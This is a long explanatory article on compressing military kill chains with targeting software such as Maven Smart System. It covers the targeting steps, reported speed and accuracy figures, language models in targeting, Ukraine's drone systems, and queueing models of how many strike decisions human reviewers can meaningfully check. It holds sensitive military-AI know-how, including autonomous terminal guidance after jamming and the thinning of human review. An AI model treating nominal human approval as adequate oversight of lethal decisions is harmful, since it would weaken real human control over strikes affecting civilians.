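# Automated kill-chain compression and the human oversight of thousands of parallel targeting decisions

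## What a kill chain is and what it means to compress one

A kill chain is the sequence of steps an armed force takes to find a target, decide whether to strike it, carry out the strike and check the result. Military manuals also call it a targeting cycle. Compressing a kill chain means shortening the time it takes to complete these steps for one target, which commanders have wanted for decades because many targets move, hide or shoot first. In recent years they have turned to software that sifts sensor data, proposes targets and pairs them with weapons. The US military's main product of this type is Palantir's Maven Smart System.

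The same software lets a headquarters pursue many targets at the same time, and people now dispute what the humans in the chain contribute. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both statements can be true, because a person may be formally present at every decision and still have little time or information for any of them.

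### One target, six steps

The six steps most common in American practice are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Other forces divide the process differently. The US Army uses four steps (decide, detect, deliver, assess), according to Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute. NATO (2016) inserts an "exploit" step before assessment.

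Suppose a truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves a shed and drives to a clearing. It will fire and move off within forty minutes. The staff who deal with it work in an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign. In this example, they follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual for all the American services.

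Finding starts before the launcher appears, when commanders set priorities and intelligence staff pick areas to watch. A drone's radar then detects a large vehicle in one of those areas. The staff can pursue the detection now, pass it to the planners for another day, keep looking, or discard it and perhaps enter it on the no-strike list, the register of things forces must not attack. If they pursue it, they nominate it for further work.

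To fix the target, they turn more sensors on it. The centre's operations staff can often decide for themselves whether to pull a second drone off another job, though the decision sometimes goes up to the air commander. Analysts then establish what the manuals call positive identification (that the vehicle is a launcher and not, say, a fuel tanker), refine its location and estimate how long it will stay exposed. The identification is itself a yes-or-no decision made by a person. The U.S. Air Force calls it "crucial to having a valid target".

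Tracking means keeping a sensor on the launcher until the strike is over. This step requires no approval, but if the launcher moves under trees and the sensor loses it, the staff must go back and fix its location again, or even find it again.

The main decision comes in the step called "target". Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, and check the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when a force may shoot. Military lawyers advise, and the approver then says yes or no. The commander of the joint force can delegate this authority to the air commander, who can pass it down to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President instead. This step can be the longest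 of the six because it has so many requirements.

In the engage step, the order goes to an aircrew or missile battery, which must receive and understand it. Identification continues up to and during the strike, so a bus pulling into the clearing can still change the decision. In the assess step, sensors record the result and somebody recommends closing the case or striking again.

People can therefore stop this strike at several points, of which approval is the best known. By the time the case reaches the approver, the analysts have already labeled the vehicle a launcher, and if they were wrong, the approver receives their mistake as an established fact.

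Armed forces were compressing this sequence well before they had AI. According to a Department of Defense manual, when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing become nearly a single step and approval takes much less time. Staff can also run steps in parallel. According to the same manual, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend heavily on intelligence collection, while the target and engage steps depend on labour and decisions. Software that speeds up only the sensor work will deliver cases sooner to the people who have to decide.

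### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The launcher is a case of dynamic targeting, which covers targets that staff find, or whose status changes, too late for the day's plan, while deliberate targeting covers targets they can plan for. In an American air campaign, the plan is an air tasking order, which assigns missions for one 24-hour period and usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. For example, if analysts knew that launchers used a particular shed, planners could schedule an on-call mission against it days ahead.

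According to the same doctrine, deliberate and dynamic targeting follow the same steps and differ only in timing. Human approval takes a different form in each, however. In deliberate targeting, the commander approves, amends or rejects a whole prioritised list, so one decision covers many targets. That decision can still be careful, because analysts, lawyers and weapons specialists may have spent days on each target. In dynamic targeting, the staff must fit the same checks into minutes. A short final approval is therefore weak evidence of poor review unless one also knows how much checking came before it. It would be worrying if a list as long as those in deliberate targeting were prepared at the pace of dynamic targeting.

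### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Most of the systems at issue are decision-support systems, which find, rank or propose targets and leave the decision to a person. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), such systems date from the 1970s; early ones relied on hand-built decision trees, and current ones learn patterns from data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon, by contrast, as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the previous edition had said "human operator", but the current glossary still defines an operator as a person.

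A program that flags the truck and suggests a missile to the launcher's hunters is decision support, while a drone that searches the valley and attacks whatever it classifies as a launcher is an autonomous weapon. The directive covers only weapon systems, so its rules on autonomy do not clearly apply to a program that only nominates targets, however many it nominates. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days; the definitions here are from the 2023 edition.

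A human in the loop must approve each strike, while a human on the loop watches and can stop strikes that otherwise proceed. Just Security matches these roles roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The difference matters most when the person is overloaded. Strikes that need approval are then delayed, and a target such as a mobile launcher can escape, but strikes that need no approval go ahead without review.

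The same weapon can have an operator in the loop or on the loop, depending on policy. The manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. Writers also use the terms loosely. Crifasi, in the Modern War Institute article, uses "human-on-the-loop" for an arrangement in which commanders make the final decision on lethal force, which most writers would call in the loop.

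The official American position has been shifting toward human supervision, at least for some steps. At a symposium in 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was asked whether every autonomous decision would always have a human in the loop. "I don't think that's possible anymore," he replied (The Washington Times, 2024). In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new, unpublished targeting doctrine. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays Bloomberg's report that a human operator initiates each action under the existing rules, whereas the new text envisages AI starting some steps under a human supervisor. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

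### Time per case, throughput and concurrency

Claims about speed in targeting often run together three quantities. Time per case is how long one target takes to pass through the chain. Throughput is the number of cases a headquarters completes per hour or per day. Concurrency is the number of cases open at the same moment. In a process that runs steadily, a simple relation that queueing theorists call Little's law connects their averages:

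concurrency = throughput × time per case

Staff issue one air tasking order a day, and each stays open for roughly five days, from setting objectives to assessing results. Multiplying the daily rate by the duration predicts about five open orders at once, which is the number the U.S. Air Force says are usually in progress.

If cases move faster and nothing else changes, fewer are therefore open at once. The load on reviewers comes from the extra cases a headquarters takes on because each one is now quick. The hypothetical figures below assume four reviewers who only review, with one assigned to each case.

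| Situation | Time per case | Throughput | Open at once | Most review time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before software | 2 hours | 10 per hour | 20 | 24 minutes |
| Faster cases, same throughput | 30 minutes | 10 per hour | 5 | 24 minutes |
| Faster cases, higher throughput | 30 minutes | 40 per hour | 20 | 6 minutes |

In the middle row, compression doesn't hurt the reviewers' work, and they may even do better because they have fewer open cases to keep in mind. In the bottom row, each case gets a quarter of the attention it got at the start, but the number of open cases is the same, so a commander who watched only that number would miss the drop in attention.

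Published figures usually give only one of the three quantities. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting GZERO Media (2026) summarised, put Maven's throughput capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Admiral Cooper was describing time when he said that parts of the process had gone from hours to seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report on staff size, finding that a 20-person team using Maven matched what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Staff size determines how many reviewers share the flow of targets.

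Extra minutes would not help an approver who lacks the facts. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that human judgment can be present in the chain without affecting the decision. She is concerned about agents built on large language models, which could decide on their own which sensor to consult next and how to reconcile conflicting reports. In the launcher case, such an agent might settle a disagreement between a radar track and a patrol's message before anyone noticed it. The approver would then judge a picture in which the agent had already resolved the doubtful points. Davidovic grants that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using such agents this way.

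### What the person is there for

Governments require human involvement without specifying its purpose. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, the United States asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies a number of minutes or a limit on cases. Whether six minutes is enough depends on what the person is supposed to accomplish in that time, and there are at least four answers to that.

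The most practical reason for human oversight is that people catch errors. If so, oversight can be measured by mixing false target nominations in with real ones, then counting how many false ones the reviewers stop and how many sound ones they wrongly reject. On this view, human presence has no value of its own, so if a second program caught more mistakes than a tired officer did, that would be a reason to use the program instead.

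Others want a person there to apply the law, which calls for judgments such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. The Department of Defense states that the decision to authorise a strike where civilians may die will not rest "solely" on a "mechanistic or numeric process". Crifasi likewise wants AI to support these judgments, not replace them. By this standard, the approver must have had the relevant facts and weighed them. If the truck really is a launcher but nobody considered the houses beside the clearing, the approval falls short even though the target was correctly identified.

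A third purpose is to have someone answer for the strike. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), describes a worry in Congress and among allies about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law. A name on an approval form meets the weakest version of this demand. The stronger version requires that the person had the authority to refuse and knew enough for refusal to be a real option; otherwise, the form does little more than identify someone to blame.

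The last answer concerns the people under attack. Many opponents of autonomous weapons hold that it is wrong in itself to kill someone whom no human being has considered, even when the target is lawful. More accurate machines would not meet this objection, because it is about whether anyone thought of the launcher's crew as people whose lives were at stake. But gunners and missile crews have long killed people they never saw or thought about individually. Anyone who presses the objection has to explain what difference it makes when a machine nominates the target, or accept that the objection also condemns a good deal of ordinary warfare.

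## How targeting software shortens each step and runs many cases at once

Maven Smart System puts all six steps of the kill chain on one screen. An analyst can open a drone's video, check a vehicle that the software has marked, request approval, pick a weapon and watch the strike without changing programs. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and were "literally moving detections left and right" between them. He is quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

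Much of the time saved comes from joining up data, which needs little AI. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project behind the software, told an interviewer that staff had spent about 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that cut the gathering time to a tenth would shorten a 100-minute task to about 13 minutes, with the analyst still spending 3 minutes on analysis.

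The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Google supplied early algorithms and withdrew after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir then built the display that became Maven Smart System. Project Maven still includes other work, such as the models that recognise objects in images, but people often call both the project and the system "Maven".

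The software has spread quickly. A five-year contract in 2024 was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These totals don't show how many people work on targeting, because the software has other uses too, such as sharing intelligence with allies. Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

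In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

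### Finding and checking the launcher

Suppose the missile launcher from the earlier example leaves its shed again, and this time the headquarters hunting it uses Maven. The software first collects data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. Its sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. People still decide where to point the sensors and which sources to connect. This step fails when important data never reaches the system. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, found that in two related jobs, ammunition supply and air tasking, getting data was a bigger obstacle than writing software. Much of the data planners needed was in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

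Next, computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. The early models did this badly. They judged each frame of a video separately, so they might recognise a truck in one frame and miss it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, author of a history of Project Maven, says that the boxes flickered on and off and that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. The team also had to choose between marking targets with an outline and with a solid blob, which could hide whatever a person was carrying on their shoulder.

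Soldiers testing Maven noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and a related system for sea drones sometimes lost track of a ship when there was spray on a lens. If the launcher's paint or the light on the clearing differs from the training pictures, the model may miss the launcher and not draw the yellow box that would prompt someone to look.

If a box does appear, an analyst accepts or rejects the label. The software makes this quick, perhaps too quick. One officer told Manson how rapidly he agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) takes the remark as a sign that people's part in targeting is shrinking. Accepting a label also confirms less than it may seem to, because "That is a launcher" can be true of a wreck, a decoy or a captured vehicle. The picture alone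 may not settle whether the launcher is a valid target.

### From a dot on the map to a strike

Maven then places the detection on a shared map with everything else it holds about the area. The map marks potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and protected places such as schools and hospitals in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The staff decide whether a radar track, an intercepted call and a yellow box all belong to the same truck. They can mistakenly merge two vehicles into one, or treat two feeds as independent when both repeat the same report. The blue outlines also depend on lists, so if nobody has recorded that a building by the clearing is now a school, the map will show it as an ordinary building.

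An algorithm proposes aircraft or missile batteries for the strike and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options on measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not mention expected harm to civilians among these measures. An officer who chose the top-ranked option would therefore still have to work out whether its warhead was too large to use with houses nearby.

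The software then sends the request up the chain of command. It tailors what each user sees to their role and security clearance (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). That protects secrets, but it can also leave an approver with less information than the analyst had. The approver still approves or rejects the request, and a user can then send the order from the same interface.

Passing targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Sending coordinates digitally removes the risk of mistyping them, but doesn't correct coordinates that were already wrong. Manson gives an example from Afghanistan in 2001, long before Maven. A targeting device ran out of battery and, when it restarted, had reset its coordinates to its own position, so the missile hit the American troops who had called for it.

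After the strike, sensors scan the clearing again, and analysts judge whether the launcher is destroyed. Maven stores the damage assessment. Smoke or a decoy can mislead the analysts, and a mistake either leaves a working launcher in the field or sends a second missile at a wreck.

Manson found that Maven's designers counted six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. The software took over three of them and made the human a supervisor at a fourth. People kept their role at the other two, including the final decision to strike. Her account rests on reporting from 2023 and 2024, before language models were in wide use.

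The software can handle many cases at once because, with enough computers, its detection models can search many feeds in parallel. Each detection becomes a record that staff pass along. While one analyst checks the launcher, another can match a weapon to a radar site and an approver can read about an ammunition depot. More computers produce more detections, but staff can check more cases only if the force adds people or spends less time on each case.

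Secure computing power is also scarce. James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, told Harper's conference audience that it was one of the department's biggest challenges. Neither he nor the other officials who have praised Maven's speed has said how many cases a headquarters typically has open at once.

### What language models add

Computer vision recognises objects, and language models work mostly with text, including the records that computer vision produces. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns across time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action. An analyst hunting the launcher might ask, in plain English, where similar vehicles had stopped in the past month and which sheds they had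 returned to.

One Palantir tool answers questions about documents that users upload, and another provides assistants that can consult a headquarters' own data. A third lets staff without programming skills build small functions on top of a model. In a 2023 demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received proposed plans and moved one forward in the same window. Models also help with paperwork, such as checking which intelligence the United States is allowed to share with an ally.

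Language models can make errors that are harder to spot than a wrong yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the picture underneath it. To catch a false sentence in a summary of 300 reports, an analyst has to go back to the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, warned in 2024 that "AI is tricky because models can have hallucinations," according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

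Until 2026, the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude as the model inside Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon replaced Claude after a contract dispute. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), he told reporters that users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them", but he gave no figures for accuracy.

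A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), people who build AI applications choose which model to use. Two headquarters could therefore put the same question to Maven and get answers from different models. Tests on one model also give little information about the error rate of its replacement.

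### How much faster, and according to whom

Most of the evidence about Maven's productivity goes back to Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Soldiers practise the whole sequence of finding possible targets, filtering out the unlawful ones and firing. They start with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. Software developers work alongside them in a 90-day cycle of building, testing and fixing. Commanders judged progress by how efficient the targeting was, not by whether the developers had delivered planned features.

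The comparison between 20 people using Maven and a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from the exercises. Probasco made it in a 2024 study, after interviewing participants and watching one event in June 2023. Later writers, including CSIS and Probasco herself in 2026, repeat it from that study, so all of these accounts rest on one finding.

Probasco doesn't report how many targets each cell handled, how long they took or how many mistakes they made, explaining that details of a system in military use were not appropriate to publish. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, in which the enemy was hiding from the targeting cell and shooting at friendly troops. It is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but it cannot show whether the 20 people were as careful as the 2,000.

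Other figures measure different things:

| Reported change | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours to under a minute | Time to pass targeting data, part of one case | Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance |
| More than 2,000 staff to about 20 | Staff needed for similar performance | Probasco, from exercises |
| Tenfold, then a further fivefold | "Targeting speed", undefined | Anonymous official in Manson's book, via CSIS |
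| 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Throughput capacity | Manson, via GZERO Media |
| 50 people for two weeks to one person for four hours | Labour to plan 1,000 strikes in a day | Palantir's Sankar, via Stan |

The official in the third row credited the tenfold gain to computer vision and the fivefold gain to language models. If the two gains multiply, targeting became fifty times faster. The fivefold gain matches the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, which suggests that "speed" here means throughput, not the time one case takes. The daily figures measure how many targets a headquarters can process, not how many it strikes, which also depends on the weapons available.

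Sankar gave the last figure on television while defending his company's product. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about fourteen seconds each, so he was presumably describing the assignment of weapons and timings, with other people handling identification and legal review.

The army has also set itself a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Probasco describes these as "high-quality decisions" that include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so a unit that rejected 950 nominations and struck 50 in an hour would meet the goal. The 18th Airborne Corps uses the same phrase for its quarterly checkups, in which people stand over analysts as they confirm or correct the software's labels. According to Kraus, the most possible targets the corps passed to Ukraine in one day with Maven's help was 267.

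### How often the detections are right

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's reporting on an early version of Maven. In tests, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites these figures and adds that the training data came largely from deserts and that the software did worse elsewhere.

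An armed force might reasonably use software that is less accurate than its analysts, because the software can search every image. Suppose 100 launchers are spread evenly across a region's imagery, along with 10,000 civilian lorries. Analysts who find 84 per cent of the launchers in the images they search, but have time for only a fifth of the images, will find about 17. Software that finds 60 per cent and searches all the images will find 60. If it also mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, it will draw 160 boxes, of which 100 are around lorries. The force could truthfully advertise the share of launchers its software finds while its analysts struggled with boxes that were mostly wrong.

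Published figures mix up the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual targets that the software finds. In Somalia, fewer than half of Maven's early detections were correct. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its software identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment, which seems to be the share of targets found. Because the two figures seem to measure different things, the higher one alone doesn't show that the Ukrainian software is better.

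Maven has probably improved since. Cogbill said in 2024 that results got better with every 90-day check, though he graded the system a "C" and said that the corps would welcome a better one. CSIS writes that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment, but it gives no new detection rate. In March 2026 Bateman and Manson (2026) were still asking, in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, how well AI performs on the battlefield. The old 60 per cent figure is therefore no guide to the current software, and the Pentagon has not published a new one.

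### Ukraine's many small chains

Much of the targeting in Ukraine happens far from a large headquarters, where drone crews and artillery units find and strike targets. A shared system called Delta connects what they see. Its video module, Vezha, uses a recognition model called Avengers to search more than 100,000 video streams a month. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* puts the time from an observer's sighting to the first shot at 15 to 20 minutes or longer when people coordinate it by hand. It gives no comparable figure for coordination with software, but says AI can cut the time analysts spend searching images by up to 90 per cent.

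Delta also supplies most of the material for a training set of 5 million labelled frames from combat missions, which Ukrainian companies can use. The frames may help with the problem of desert-trained models, since they come from the places where crews will use the software.

When the kill chain is spread across many crews, the attention each case gets need not fall as the number of cases rises. If 1,000 crews each pursue one target, each crew has only its own case to consider. However, a crew in a trench is unlikely to have a lawyer beside it or a second sensor to call on, so it may have time to think but little to check its judgment against.

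Unlike headquarters, drone crews also have to deal with the enemy jamming the radio link between operator and drone, often in the last stretch before the target. They can trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone to stay connected, or let the drone finish the attack by itself. In the second case, the operator marks a vehicle on the video, onboard software stores its appearance, and the drone steers towards it even if the link breaks.

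A person has chosen the target, so the drone resembles the weapons that the Pentagon's 2023 directive calls semi-autonomous. But if a family walks up to the vehicle after the link is lost, nobody can call off the strike. The software may also lose the vehicle and lock onto a similar one nearby. Ukraine's defence ministry says the final decision to engage stays with a human, but for such a drone that decision comes before the last seconds of flight.

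The next step would be a drone that picks its own target. Manson told Hendrix that American planners want such drones for a possible war over Taiwan, where they expect heavy jamming. Their attempt to put Maven's ship-recognition algorithms on cheap drones did not go well, because the algorithms were hard to install on commercial drones and the drones' makers thought their own software was good enough.

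### The steps that stay slow

Software has shortened the search for targets and the movement of data far more than it has shortened the judgments in between. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists finding, fixing, tracking and choosing a weapon as the steps that AI speeds up, but not the strike or the assessment. The published American figures include no before-and-after times for positive identification, estimating civilian harm or assessing damage.

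Positive identification is slow because a second look at the same image adds little. To learn whether the launcher is live or a decoy, the staff may need another sensor, an intercepted message or half an hour of watching who approaches it. Better software can find an existing report faster, but it can't make a drone arrive overhead sooner.

Estimating civilian harm depends on facts that cameras often miss, such as how many people are asleep in the house by the clearing. A program can calculate in seconds how far a warhead's fragments will travel, but an estimate of the number of people based on old population data may be precise but wrong for that night. Staff must also decide whether the expected harm is acceptable, and faster calculation does not replace that decision.

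Damage assessment requires a sensor to return after the strike, when commanders may want it elsewhere. A hole in a roof doesn't show what the blast did to the equipment inside. Cogbill listed damage assessment among the things his corps still had to improve.

These slow steps limit what the fast ones can achieve. Suppose Maven nominates 40 launchers an hour and the staff can properly identify 15. The queue grows by 25 an hour and reaches 100 after four hours. Most of those launchers will have driven off by then, since each stays in the open for only 40 minutes. The headquarters can let some launchers go, find more staff and sensors, or identify each launcher less thoroughly.

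## How many targeting decisions a staff can review

When a headquarters nominates targets faster than its staff can check them, a queue forms. Its length depends on how many people review, how long each review takes and how evenly the nominations arrive. Simple calculations show that delays become a problem well before every reviewer is busy all the time.

### The time budget

Twenty reviewers who never pause supply 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 person-seconds an hour. If they face 1,000 decisions an hour, which is the US Army's goal, each decision gets 72 person-seconds. In general,

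time per decision = 3,600 × R / λ

where R is the number of reviewers, λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the number of nominations arriving per hour, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

The 72 seconds must cover everyone's work on the case. If an analyst, a lawyer, a weapons specialist and an approver each review it, they have 18 seconds each. If only one commander has the authority to approve, that person has 3.6 seconds per decision, however large the staff is.

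Suppose instead that each decision needs five minutes. A thousand decisions would take 5,000 person-minutes, enough to occupy about 83 people for a full hour. A real staff would need more people than that. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. If reviewers were busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, five-minute reviews would take 119 people, and the original 20 reviewers would have 50 seconds per decision.

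These are averages, and nominations vary widely. If 900 of the 1,000 are obvious mistakes that a reviewer can dismiss in ten seconds, the dismissals take 9,000 person-seconds and leave ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. If only half are obvious mistakes, the rest get a little over two minutes each. A staff could therefore reach 1,000 decisions an hour and still review the serious candidates with care, provided that most of the software's nominations are plainly wrong. Better software would remove the easy dismissals and leave a larger share of hard cases, so reviewers would have more work at the same throughput.

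### How many cases are open

Little's law, the relation between concurrency, throughput and time per case, is usually written

L = λW

where L is the average number of open cases, λ is the average rate at which cases arrive, and W is the average time each one stays open. If 5,000 nominations arrive in a day, the daily capacity reported for Maven, and each stays open for 12 hours, then L = 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 open cases. If each stays open for one hour, about 208 are open.

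The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of review, as long as cases close as fast as they open over the long run. Otherwise the backlog never settles at an average.

Open cases need rechecking because the facts behind them go out of date, as when a launcher moves or a family returns to a house. If each of the 2,500 open cases needed a one-minute recheck every hour, the rechecks would keep about 42 people busy at all times. Reviewing each day's 5,000 nominations once, for five minutes each, would occupy only 17. Closing cases within an hour would cut the rechecking to the work of three or four people.

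### Why queues grow before the staff is full

Little's law gives the number of open cases once the time per case is known, but that time depends partly on how long cases wait. To estimate the wait, engineers often model a person as a single server with a queue. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) describes such a model for an operator supervising several drones. Requests arrive at a rate λ, and the operator can handle them at a rate μ. The same model fits a reviewer facing a stream of nominations.

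The reviewer's load is λ/μ, the share of the time that he or she is busy. In the simplest version of the model, the average time from a nomination's arrival to the end of its review is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

and the share of cases that take longer than some time t is e^(−(μ − λ)t), where e is about 2.718. Take a reviewer who needs one minute per case on average, so that μ is one case a minute, and suppose that the force loses any target it has not decided on within ten minutes.

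| Load | Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Average open cases | Share missing the 10-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 2 minutes | 1 | 0.7% |
| 70% | 42 | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 | 5% |
| 90% | 54 | 10 minutes | 9 | 37% |
| 95% | 57 | 20 minutes | 19 | 61% |

The review itself takes one minute on average in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 90 to 95 per cent load adds only three cases an hour but doubles the average time to a decision, because a reviewer cannot save up idle time. If nothing arrives for five minutes and then six nominations come at once, the reviewer cannot use those five minutes to review them. At half load, the reviewer has plenty of spare time afterwards to clear the backlog. At 95 per cent load, the reviewer has only three spare minutes an hour, and the next cluster usually arrives before the last one has cleared.

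### Where targeting departs from the model

The figures in the table rest on several assumptions. One reviewer takes nominations in order of arrival and works at a constant average pace. Nominations arrive independently at a steady average rate. Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Every nomination stays in the queue until the reviewer reaches it, even if the target has gone, and the process has run long enough to reach a steady state.

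Waits would be shorter under some other assumptions. If every review took exactly one minute, the average time to a decision at 90 per cent load would be 5.5 minutes instead of 10. Sharing a queue would shorten waits much more. Twenty reviewers sharing one queue at 90 per cent load could handle 1,080 cases an hour, averaging one minute each, and a nomination would wait only about 17 seconds on average before review began. Analysts can often share a queue, but approvers usually cannot because few people hold the authority to approve, so the long waits in the table are more likely for approvers than for analysts.

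Sharing doesn't help a staff whose total load exceeds its capacity. If each review takes five minutes, the same 20 people can complete 240 cases an hour. If 1,000 cases arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 760 an hour.

Reviewers can also fall behind when nominations come in clumps, for instance when a satellite passes over or an enemy attack begins. Repeat reviews add to the load. If reviewers return a case for another look after one review in five, the total number of reviews rises by a quarter, and a reviewer who would have been at 80 per cent load is at 100.

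Sudden increases may also harm performance directly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Small changes in the number of drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but when the number jumped by eight, people were less accurate than when they saw the same number without a jump. These were online volunteers doing a simple task, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in a headquarters. But the result suggests that a staff used to 20 cases an hour may handle a sudden rise to 60 less well than a staff that sees 60 every hour.

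The largest departure from the model is that people change their pace. In the model, a rise from 30 to 54 cases an hour causes delay. A reviewer under pressure can prevent the delay by spending 33 seconds on each case instead of a minute, which brings the load back to 50 per cent. The queue then looks normal even though the quality of the checks has fallen.

### How many machines one person can supervise

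A reviewer may deal with a case once and move on, but a supervisor has to keep returning to the same machines. Engineers measure that capacity as fan-out. Suppose a drone can search on its own for nine minutes before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes one minute. The nine minutes are its neglect time (NT), and the one minute is the interaction time (IT). A full cycle lasts NT + IT, or ten minutes, and in that time the operator can fit in ten one-minute interactions, one for each of ten drones. Fan-out (FO) is therefore

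FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The formula also applies to open cases. A case that needs a one-minute recheck every hour has a neglect time of 59 minutes, so one person could keep 60 such cases up to date.

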